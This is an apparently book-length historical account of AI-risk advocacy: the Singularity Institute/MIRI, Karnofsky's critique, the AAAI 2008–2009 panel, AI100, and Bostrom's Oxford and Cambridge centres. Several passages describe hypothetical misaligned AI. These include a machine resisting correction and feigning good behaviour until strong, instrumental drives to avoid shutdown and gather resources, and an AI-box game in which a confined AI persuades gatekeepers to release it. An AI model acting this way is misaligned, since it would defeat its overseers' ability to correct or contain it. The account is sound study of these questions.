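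Yudkowsky argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous might still not see its goal as foolish, because observations can count against its beliefs about facts but not against its goals. If programmers who lived before Copernicus had built a general AI, it could still have discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, because observations would have contradicted what they had told it. But a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can learn that people hate the idea and still keep that goal. Good's 1959 definition of learning had implied much the same.

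A self-improving machine would protect its goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. A machine would likewise avoid rewriting itself to pursue a different goal. This helps if the goal is right, since it may then survive a million changes to the machine's code. But a machine with the wrong goal would have the same reason to resist correction, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

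So the builders would have to put the right values in, and Yudkowsky thought those values were too complicated to write down. His example was a proposal by Bill Hibbard, the critic of Bringsjord's paper, to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and to reward them for producing it. Yudkowsky compared this with a story, probably a legend, about an army neural network that seemed to detect tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He argued that a machine rewarded for smiles might similarly learn to pursue smiles rather than happiness, and fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

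Hibbard replied that the tank story did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. By then he had also replaced the proposal. In his 2004 version, people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would then reinforce its actions. Companies now train language models in a broadly similar way, using people's ratings to train one model, which then scores another model's answers.

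Progress since 2008 has weakened the claim that values are hard to state. A language model trained on human writing can usually identify which outcomes people would find horrible without being given a list. Yudkowsky and colleagues had themselves suggested in 2010 that a machine might learn values by watching people and asking them questions. The claim that intelligence does not bring values with it has held up better, because a system can describe kindness accurately without being disposed to act kindly. Researchers still disagree about how far training can instill that disposition.

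In 2004 Yudkowsky made his own proposal for what to tell the machine, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Programmers would ask the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had reflected longer on what kind of people they wished to be, and to act where those improved wishes agree. They would not write down a moral code, because people's moral views change and sometimes improve. A machine that had permanently adopted the values of 1800 might now be trying to restore slavery. The proposal gives no way to compute the improved wishes. It is also unclear how much those of billions of people would agree, and someone would still have to choose which changes to a person count as improvements.

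### Blogs, conferences and fellows

In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Ray Kurzweil only wanted to predict the Singularity and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". The institute had trouble finding people who would try to influence the Singularity.

Yudkowsky also used role-play to persuade people. Twice in 2002, he played an AI locked in a computer while a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and both gatekeepers agreed to let him out. The games seem to support Vernor Vinge's view that a confined AI could talk people into releasing it, but Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what worked or whether it would work on a less sympathetic gatekeeper.

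The blogs were much more effective. Hanson launched *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there about how people reason badly and how they might do better. He founded his own site, LessWrong, in February 2009 and finished the essays, known as the Sequences, that April. Most of them are not about AI. In 2003 he had been planning a book on rationality to attract talented people, and the blogs served that purpose instead. A Harry Potter novel he began publishing online in 2010 also attracted people, including at least four of the major donors of 2013, who first came across the institute through it.

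Hanson was not persuaded. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued at length over whether a single AI project could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected that it could, while Hanson thought improvements would spread among many competitors. To its credit, the institute later published the exchange, with its best critic's arguments at length, as a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

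The Singularity Summit, a yearly conference held from 2006 to 2012 and first hosted at Stanford University, reached a wider public, including scientists and investors who would not have read a mailing list. DeepMind's founders met one of their first investors through people connected to the summit. But the talks covered future technology in general, and many speakers did not share the institute's fears.

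From 2009 the institute also invited visiting fellows to live and work with its staff for weeks or months. Staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that the programme cost about $15,000 a month and had nearly paid for itself in donations, according to his interview notes (Karnofsky, 2011). One person who had been involved remembered a scoring system in which fellows earned points for conference papers, popularity on LessWrong, cleaning the house and driving people around, but not for other administrative work.

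### Who paid

The institute was very small at first, with about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI*, an essay by an outsider who read its tax filings in 2011 to decide whether to donate. Until 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants. Its income rose from 2006, after the investor Peter Thiel agreed to match up to $100,000 of other donations. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000.

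The later figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, except those for 2009, which Karnofsky published. Programme income came mostly from Summit ticket sales and sponsorship.

| Year | Total income | Spending | Donations | Programme income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $632,000 | $541,000 (budget) | | |
| 2010 | $915,000 | $645,000 | $756,000 | $159,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $956,000 | $664,000 | $282,000 |
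| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 |
| 2014 | $1,128,000 | $948,000 | $1,238,000 | $7,000 |

(Donations exceed total income in 2014 because the institute lost money on assets it sold.)

Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $250,000 in the year before February 2011, between a third and a half of all the money it received. That winter Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans together matched another $125,000 of donations. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists all three as donors of at least $500,000, Thiel through his foundation.

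In February 2011 the institute had four full-time employees, on salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, and three other people who received room, board and $1,500 a month. It was the main organisation working on the dangers of superhuman AI, and it was about this small for most of its first decade. It was also badly run. In 2009 a former contractor stole $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and an intern noticed the theft.

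### Karnofsky's critique

Readers kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. Karnofsky agreed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the institute a good use of donors' money (GiveWell 2010). In 2011 he discussed the institute with Tallinn, and Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic, joined their first phone call. In the published exchange, Tallinn argued for tools such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it behaved abnormally (GiveWell 2011). Karnofsky doubted that anyone could tell what such work was worth so far in advance.

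Karnofsky published his full case, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He began by supposing that the institute had designed a superintelligence with a proof that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the proof. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He argued that cryptographers regularly find mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice, and that here nobody would have tested the theory by experiment before the world's fate depended on it.

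Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer way to build powerful AI, which was to make it a "tool" rather than an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. A tool then shows that action and its likely consequences to a person, whereas an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive it. Since programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, he expected them to build tools, and he thought a tool with general intelligence could help people solve the rest of the problem. In his view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by working on goals for agents.

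Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a program a tool does not make its calculations safe. He allowed that tools might be somewhat safer, but thought that "safe math is rare and hard" under either name. Another reader argued that people can check driving directions, but would get the most value from a superhuman machine by following large, complicated plans that they did not understand. Having a person carry out the plan makes little difference if they can't evaluate it.

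A system administrator raised a more practical objection. Once a program he had written answered a question reliably, he let it act on its answers, because checking each one was tedious. Companies have since done the same with language models, which they first sold for answering questions and now allow to act in email and software. Karnofsky had foreseen that somebody might build agents to gain an advantage. He answered that anyone so reckless would not bother with Friendliness theory either. This is a fair point against the institute, but it does not make tools a stable solution.

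Karnofsky also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. That forecast has held up poorly, since alignment is now a large research subject at the companies that build AI. His view of method has held up better, because most of what researchers have since learned about making models safe has come, as he expected, from experiments on working systems.

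His complaints about the organisation were harder to answer. He said its staff wrote about rationality but had few achievements that would impress an outsider. In 2011 he had asked them why they did not prove themselves with something useful and harmless, such as translation software, and they said that publishing general insights into AI might help someone build a dangerous system. He found few experts who endorsed their arguments. Thiel and Kurzweil were supporters, but neither had publicly endorsed the need for a theory of Friendliness. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money aside for better organisations.

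Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011 after starting as an intern that April, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and agreed with much of it. He said the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons it had never clearly explained. He added in the comments that he had no management experience and had mostly done what the standard books advised. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation and had relied on others who couldn't either. Both responses were unusually frank, and Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's in the institute's favour.

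### A new name and a mathematical agenda

Some of the changes were under way before Karnofsky's critique. The institute consolidated its bank accounts, published a strategic plan and monthly progress reports, and moved its rationality training into a separate organisation. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a business that taught executives about new technology. *The Singularity Wars* describes how the sale included the word "Singularity", which by then suggested general enthusiasm for gadgets. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It spent about half as much that year as in 2012.

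The institute also changed its official purpose, which in 2000 was to create a superhuman AI. From 2013 it aimed to ensure that such an AI had "a positive impact", mainly through research and advice, and to build one itself only "as necessary".

The research was mathematical, and much of it was done at workshops that began in November 2012. One central problem was how a machine could keep its goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. A machine might accept a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will act well. If the new version reasons by the same rules, that proof has to assume that whatever those rules prove is true. But theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. At the first workshop, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, and others tried to get around this by letting a system assign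 probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

By October 2013, MIRI had still not written down the rest of its research problems for outsiders. In a conversation about strategy published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he needed to describe them as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein completed the proper version, a technical agenda, at the end of 2014. It covered how a machine should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself, which they called "Vingean reflection" after Vernor Vinge. It also covered how to build a machine that would let people correct it or switch it off, a property MIRI called "corrigibility".

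The questions MIRI raised are the part of its work that outside researchers have used most. Corrigibility became a standard term, and the field came to accept that an AI will pursue a badly stated goal in ways its designers would hate, though Wiener had already warned of this. Developers of language models have made much less use of MIRI's decision theory and logic, because those models do not rewrite themselves by proving theorems. Karnofsky had warned that working on Friendliness so early was like designing Facebook before the internet, and the comparison was about right for the work on decision theory and logic.

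MIRI also had an effect through its readers. The standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI in its third edition in December 2009, more than four years before Russell began warning the public, though this does not show that Yudkowsky persuaded him. Christiano later helped develop a method of training AI systems on human judgements, which bore little resemblance to the mathematics of the workshop. Karnofsky's view of MIRI improved enough that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he went on to lead, had given it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

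### From research to a call for a halt

In 2018 MIRI began to keep most new research private by default, in case it helped people build more powerful AI. Donations from cryptocurrency holders gave it far more money than it was used to, and it took in $25.6 million in 2021. But its leaders were losing confidence that anyone would solve the AI safety problem in time. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had turned to policy and public communication in 2023, and that it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It also set up a team to study how governments could enforce such an agreement. In 2024 it spent $6.5 million and took in $1.5 million.

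Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers using current methods cannot choose what a superintelligence will want, so building one will kill everyone, including its developers. The conclusion is close to Joy's, which the institute had once rejected. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had cited Joy's essay but argued that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce. Their reasons were that AI promised such large benefits and such an advantage over competitors, and both reasons are stronger now.

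## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI researchers, convened a panel of 25 people to study the long-term effects of AI on society. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel looked into some of the same dangers as the Singularity Institute, which hardly any established AI researchers supported at the time.

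Horvitz seems to have worried less about superhuman machines than about leaving the subject to people outside the field. "Sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement," he said in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009). He compared excitement about such machines to some Christians' belief in the Rapture, in which God takes believers up to heaven.

Under its terms of reference, which AAAI still has on its website, the panel was to respond to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control", separate the myths from the real possibilities, and consider whether AI needed guidelines. The document cites I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge on the Singularity, so their influence here is unusually easy to trace, although the panel took up their ideas partly to calm people down. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in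 1965…* (2009) reports that John Markoff, the Times reporter, learned from Horvitz about Good, who had died in April 2009.

Three panel members had already worked on the problem that Weld and Etzioni raised in 1994. Oren Etzioni had co-written the original call, Milind Tambe had co-written a reply, and Diana Spears had written *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* under the name Gordon. None of the panel's members came from the Singularity Institute.

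### The comparison with 1975

After several months of emails and phone calls, most of the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Asilomar is famous for a 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, then a new technique for moving genetic material between organisms. Biologists had halted some experiments because they feared the results might be dangerous. More than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers came to discuss the risks, and the discussions led to safety guidelines that let the research continue.

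Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the symbolism of scientists taking responsibility for their work, and they hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the 1975 report. But they thought the comparison ended there, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem in a fast-moving field, whereas AI had progressed so gradually that its own researchers were somewhat disappointed. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, who were reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which was soon to be released as a film.

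In the 2015 slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman added a more practical difference. Recombinant DNA experiments posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, and physical containment and a ban on certain experiments dealt with much of it. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the technologies inside them, such as face recognition, which already existed, or autonomous control, which self-driving cars need.

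Selman's later argument is better. Although slow progress is a good reason not to halt research, it is a poor reason to delay safety work, because a slow-moving field has more time to prepare.

### What the panel concluded

The panel split into three groups. The group on pace and control, led by David McAllester, looked at whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. It reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It wanted scientists to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why researchers felt comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

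The interim report does not explain this comfort, but Campbell (2009) gives one reason in *Smart machines*, in *New Scientist*, citing a presentation that panel members gave in July. Most members accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible in theory, but they knew of no project that could lead to a machine capable of improving itself. All the members agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, and their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years.

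Such a wide range of estimates makes it hard to reassure the public. Someone who expects human-level AI in 1,000 years can reasonably leave the problem to others, but if it might arrive in 20, a reassurance has to explain why people would keep control of it. A good explanation may have existed, since a machine could match people at most tasks without being able to overpower them, but the interim report doesn't give one.

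McAllester's group did ask for safety research, however. Its members felt that more work would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", so that fewer systems would surprise their designers. Some also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion properly, distinguish different kinds, and work out how likely and how dangerous each would be. Most of the panel doubted that the danger was real but still thought this research worth doing. Weld and Etzioni had made a similar appeal in 1994.

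Milind Tambe's group on shorter-term problems was more worried, especially about crime. The interim report describes malicious software that would learn about a person or an organisation over a long period and then secretly act against them. At the July presentation, panel members described a smartphone virus that would read its victim's messages, diary and bank details and use them to impersonate the victim, with little guidance from the thieves. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University thought AI researchers could already build one, and said that if they could, organised criminals could too.

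Horvitz and Selman recommended research on defences against such an attack, though they knew of none. Lack of evidence was therefore evidently not why the panel was calm about superhuman machines. Its members could imagine writing the virus, but none of them knew how to begin building a machine that improved itself.

Tambe's group also recommended research on using AI to protect privacy, on passing control between people and machines, and on programs that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Research on such explanations is now a large part of AI safety, though the panel presented it mainly as a way to help people and machines work together.

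The group on ethics and law, under David Waltz, asked who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and whether existing law was adequate for machines that choose medical treatments or targets for weapons. It also discussed machines that simulate feelings, and what it would mean for people to deal with a system that appears to care about them but feels nothing. Horvitz had recently built such a system to ask patients about their symptoms. When a mother said her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician who said they had no time for such sympathy told Horvitz it was a great idea.

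### How the press reported it

Horvitz, Selman and six of the panelists presented the findings on 15 July 2009 at IJCAI, an international AI conference in Pasadena, in a one-hour session listed in the programme as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*. Ten days later, the Times reported that computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. A photograph of a robot that could plug itself into an electrical socket was captioned "Servant now, master later?" Further down, the article reported that the researchers generally discounted superintelligence and were more concerned about criminals and jobs.

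The Week's *When robots outsmart us* repeated the alarming part, that AAAI was considering "self-imposed limits" on technology that might get out of control. It also quoted a commentator who thought people's fear of technology was a bigger threat than any robot.

The alarm in the newspaper's account came from participants. Horvitz told its reporter that some research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory, an idea that does not appear in the interim report. Mitchell said he had gone to Asilomar thinking that Bill Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting made him want to speak out. The issue he singled out was the vast amount of data that companies and others collect about people's lives, which suggests that he had not come round to Joy's view.

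The interim report came out in August, so Horvitz and Selman may have stressed reassurance partly because of the headlines. But Campbell had already reported the scepticism in July, so they did not make it up afterwards.

### The missing final report and the critics

The Times expected a full report later in 2009. The interim report said that the final one had "not yet been issued", and the sentence was still there when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the text in a book called *Singularity Hypotheses*. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel offers only the interim report and the slides from Pasadena, so the final report almost certainly never appeared. (AAAI did better with a later presidential panel, on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) published that one's findings in full, on 17 topics.)

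The panel had advised scientists to share the rationale for their comfort, but people who worried about superhuman machines could not find a published rationale to argue with. In 2010, the Singularity Institute gave a general answer to anyone who called its concerns premature. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, but argued that past overconfidence about AI did not guarantee future failure, and that researchers now had faster hardware and enormous datasets. With so much at stake, it seemed best to them to allow for the possibility that AI would arrive within decades.

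Bill Hibbard, whose proposal for training machines on human happiness Yudkowsky had criticised, attacked the panel by name. He argued in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) that brains are physical, that technology can eventually do anything physically possible, and that machines much more intelligent than people would therefore probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. The panel had already accepted most of this. The dispute was over the date, which his argument from physics doesn't provide, though he also pointed to the progress of IBM's question-answering system Watson. He conceded that people might well keep control of such machines, but he worried about which people would, since a dictator with a loyal robot army might be impossible to overthrow.

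The 2012 reprint carried two replies. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the panel's doubts reflected researchers' frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and that one might come quite soon. He mentioned "deep machine learning" as a promising niche, in the same year that a deep network won the image-recognition contest. He warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, who had predicted the end of the human era, was much milder. He agreed with the panel that research on collaboration between people and machines was valuable, and thought that this research, along with continued discussion, was the most important way to secure a good outcome.

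Other researchers, including some on the panel, thought the whole subject premature. Tom Dietterich pointed out in 2009 that much AI research was producing "idiot-savants", systems that were good at one narrow thing. Grosz and Stone, both former panel members, developed the point in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). They argued that driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms, and that people are wrong to assume a machine that does one intelligent thing can do others. They wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". Their argument described the systems of the time accurately, but it was a weak basis for predicting what researchers would build next.

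### Selman's account of changed opinion

In August 2013 Stuart Russell chaired a discussion called "What If We Succeed?" at the same conference series. According to Bryson's *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013), the speakers included Sebastian Thrun, who had been on the AAAI panel, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Unlike the AAAI panel, the discussion included one of the outsiders who worried about superintelligence alongside leading AI researchers.

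Selman spoke on 4 January 2015 at the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), in a session with Nick Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. According to his slides, the general feeling in 2009 had been that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently.

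Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had written programs that could plan, search and reason, assuming that something else would supply a description of the world, which a robot could not produce itself. Even Stanley, the Stanford car that drove itself across a desert in 2005, was in his view more or less blind. Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to all the older methods at once, which made many of them useful. He admitted that the field had not expected this. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the 1980s, and many researchers had given up on them before faster computers and more data made them work.

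He still saw large gaps, including a lack of common sense, which he illustrated with the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A reader knows that "it" means the table, because Styrofoam is weak, but programs in 2015 could not reliably work this out. Language models now handle such sentences easily.

Selman cited no survey, so his "good fraction" is an impression, and he gave it to an audience that had come to discuss AI safety. But he was well placed to judge, because he had co-chaired the panel whose mood he was describing. His explanation also bears on the influence of the earlier calls, since he credited the change to laboratory results and did not mention any argument by Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky. Their arguments had been available in 2009, and the panel had reviewed some of them without being much moved.

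He said researchers had not agreed on what to do, but he thought safeguards were more promising than bans. One possibility was to prove mathematically that a system would stay within certain limits, which is hard when its surroundings are new or unpredictable. Another was to have separate AI programs monitor a running system, which AI companies now do routinely. The 2015 letter, published the same month, cites the panel as an earlier response to the same concerns.

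### The One Hundred Year Study

The panel's most lasting product is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, says that the study "has its roots" in the panel, whose questions were too large for a single inquiry. He proposed it to Stanford in early 2014, and it began that December. According to GeekWire, he and his wife, Mary, paid for it. A standing committee recruits a new group of experts about every five years to assess AI and its effects, and the plan is to continue for at least a century.

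AI100 is probably the closest anyone has come to the association Good proposed in 1970. Horvitz listed 18 topics for the study, including criminal uses of AI, methods for verifying that autonomous systems behave safely, and loss of control. On loss of control, he asked what research would help and wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He also expected that delays in putting useful AI into hospitals and cars would keep doing more harm than the problems some people feared. AI100 therefore studies the whole field, and safety research is a small part of its work.

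Several panel members went on to run the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Barbara Grosz chaired its first standing committee and Peter Stone its first study panel, and Sheila McIlraith chairs the committee now. Grosz's slides for a 2015 conference, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed among the 2009 findings that deep learning might bring a sudden jump in abilities, and that AI researchers disagreed about loss of control. Neither point is in the interim report. The panel may well have discussed both, since Andrew Ng, an early advocate of deep learning, was at Asilomar, but the public version in 2009 conveyed more confidence and agreement than the slides.

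AI100's reports record how experts' views changed afterwards. The 2016 report concentrated on life in North American cities and gave little weight to positions it judged too optimistic or too pessimistic. The 2021 report, as summarised by the World Economic Forum (2021), still called worries about superintelligent machines premature and treated incompetent machines as the greater concern. The third report came out in November 2026. One of its main conclusions, as listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Eight years after Grosz and Stone had called general-purpose AI science fiction, the report's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said that general-purpose AI tools had become "an everyday reality" since 2021, in a statement quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100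 report*.

The AAAI panel's shorter-term concerns have held up well. The 2026 report names cybersecurity as a major area of risk and describes military AI as a transformative force in current wars. The panel's scepticism about loss of control is harder to judge. No large-scale loss of control has happened in the 17 years since, so the members were right if they meant only that it was not close in 2009. But they doubted an intelligence explosion because no project seemed likely to produce a machine that could improve itself, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. The panel's shortest estimate for human-level AI was 20 years, which would be 2029.

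## Nick Bostrom and the research centres at Oxford and Cambridge

Nick Bostrom tried to make human extinction an academic subject seven years before the AAAI panel met. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), he complained that there was more scholarly work "on the life-habits of the dung fly" than on the disasters that could end humanity's prospects. He called for research, more public awareness and a way for countries to share the cost of reducing the risks. He was at Yale when the paper appeared. By the end of 2012, Oxford and Cambridge each had a centre for the subject.

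### What counts as existential

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft and a fatal crash might each affect one person, but the victim can recover only from the theft. An existential risk is the equivalent of the fatal crash for all of humanity. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify, however many people it killed, because humanity could recover from it.

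The risk of human extinction gave scholars a reason to study AI alongside engineered diseases and nuclear war. People usually learn from early accidents how to manage a danger, but nobody can learn from one that leaves no survivors. Every country would also benefit if someone reduced such a risk, so each has a reason to let others pay for the work.

The contentious word in the definition is "potential". Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humanity survived but never developed far more advanced technology, so relinquishment on a large enough scale could itself be the catastrophe. Someone who would be happy for people to carry on much as they are for another million years can fear extinction and still reject that part of the definition. (Bostrom had heard the other side, since he thanked Bill Joy for discussing the paper with him.)

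Instead of relinquishment, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as vaccines. He wanted superintelligence early, as I. J. Good had, because it could help with the other dangers.

Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He said this figure was only his opinion, but his call for research didn't depend on it, because even a 1 per cent chance would have justified paying a few researchers.

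### A three-year project at Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin, a businessman who had funded a new school at Oxford to study the problems of the 21st century, provided the first money. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, tells the institute's history from the inside and warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Their first big project, which had European Union funding, was about the ethics of enhancing people's mental abilities.

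AI became FHI's main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012. It also held conferences where philosophers met people who built AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke at the January 2011 conference, where Bostrom circulated an early manuscript.

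Stuart Russell gave the main address at an FHI conference in September 2013, the year before his public warnings. This contact with Bostrom's circle may have influenced him, but he had chaired the "What If We Succeed?" discussion a month before the conference, so his interest can hardly have come entirely from Oxford.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and Singularity Institute donor. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price writes in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that he already knew of Good's intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone who had made a career in software. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees,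 a former president of the Royal Society who worried mostly about biotechnology. In November 2012 the three announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

The influence behind the Cambridge centre is unusually easy to trace from person to person. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how Tallinn came across one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, wrote a program to collect the rest and spent most of a year reading them. Yudkowsky convinced Tallinn, who interested Price, who recruited Rees. The University of Cambridge's announcement instead opened with Good's 1965 paper, which it wrongly placed in *New Scientist*. Good was a more fitting predecessor for a Cambridge centre because he had trained there, but nothing in Price's account suggests that Good's paper prompted Price to act.

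Price had seen no strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn and no compelling reason to be confident, and he thought this uncertainty was enough to justify some work.

*Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, posted in 2013, explains that the founders had announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding. Tallinn contributed close to $200,000, and FHI lent its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, to manage the new centre. The two centres applied together to the European Research Council, which, CSER reported, ranked the bid highly but turned it down. A three-year grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for research on extreme technological risk began only in October 2015.

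Both centres wanted academic respectability for a subject that sounded like science fiction. Price said that failing to investigate a real risk because it seemed silly was an extra danger. The Cambridge centre also worked on climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons. Tallinn called those subjects "gateway drugs" that might draw people towards AI, though Rees must have seen them differently.

The press mostly treated the centres lightheartedly. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and ended, "Survival of the human race permitting, the centre will launch next year." The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) added "believe it or not". Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, reported the founders' views seriously the same day. A later headline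 about FHI read "Wanted: three boffins to save the world from the 'AI apocalypse'". The mockery probably did little harm, since reporters attracted by the robot angle also printed what Price and Rees said.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Yudkowsky had made earlier versions of much of its central argument, but Bostrom set it out in more orderly form and for a wider audience. In steps, it runs:

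1. People may one day build a machine far more intelligent than they are.
2. The machine's intelligence would not settle what its goal was.
3. For almost any goal, it would have reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources.
4. If it improved quickly enough, it could become too powerful for anyone to stop.
5. So unless its goal took proper account of people, the result would probably be disastrous for them.

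Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the second step the orthogonality thesis, the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach a goal. A machine could be very skilled at these and have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

The third step comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals will not be harmless unless people design them carefully. Omohundro's usual example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and more computing power would help it win more games. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that his nine-year-old nephew followed this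 easily, while adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to argue.

Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. He also thought a machine would normally protect its goal from alteration, but might change it on purpose if that made others willing to trust it.

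The fourth step depends on speed. In the book, the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows is:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

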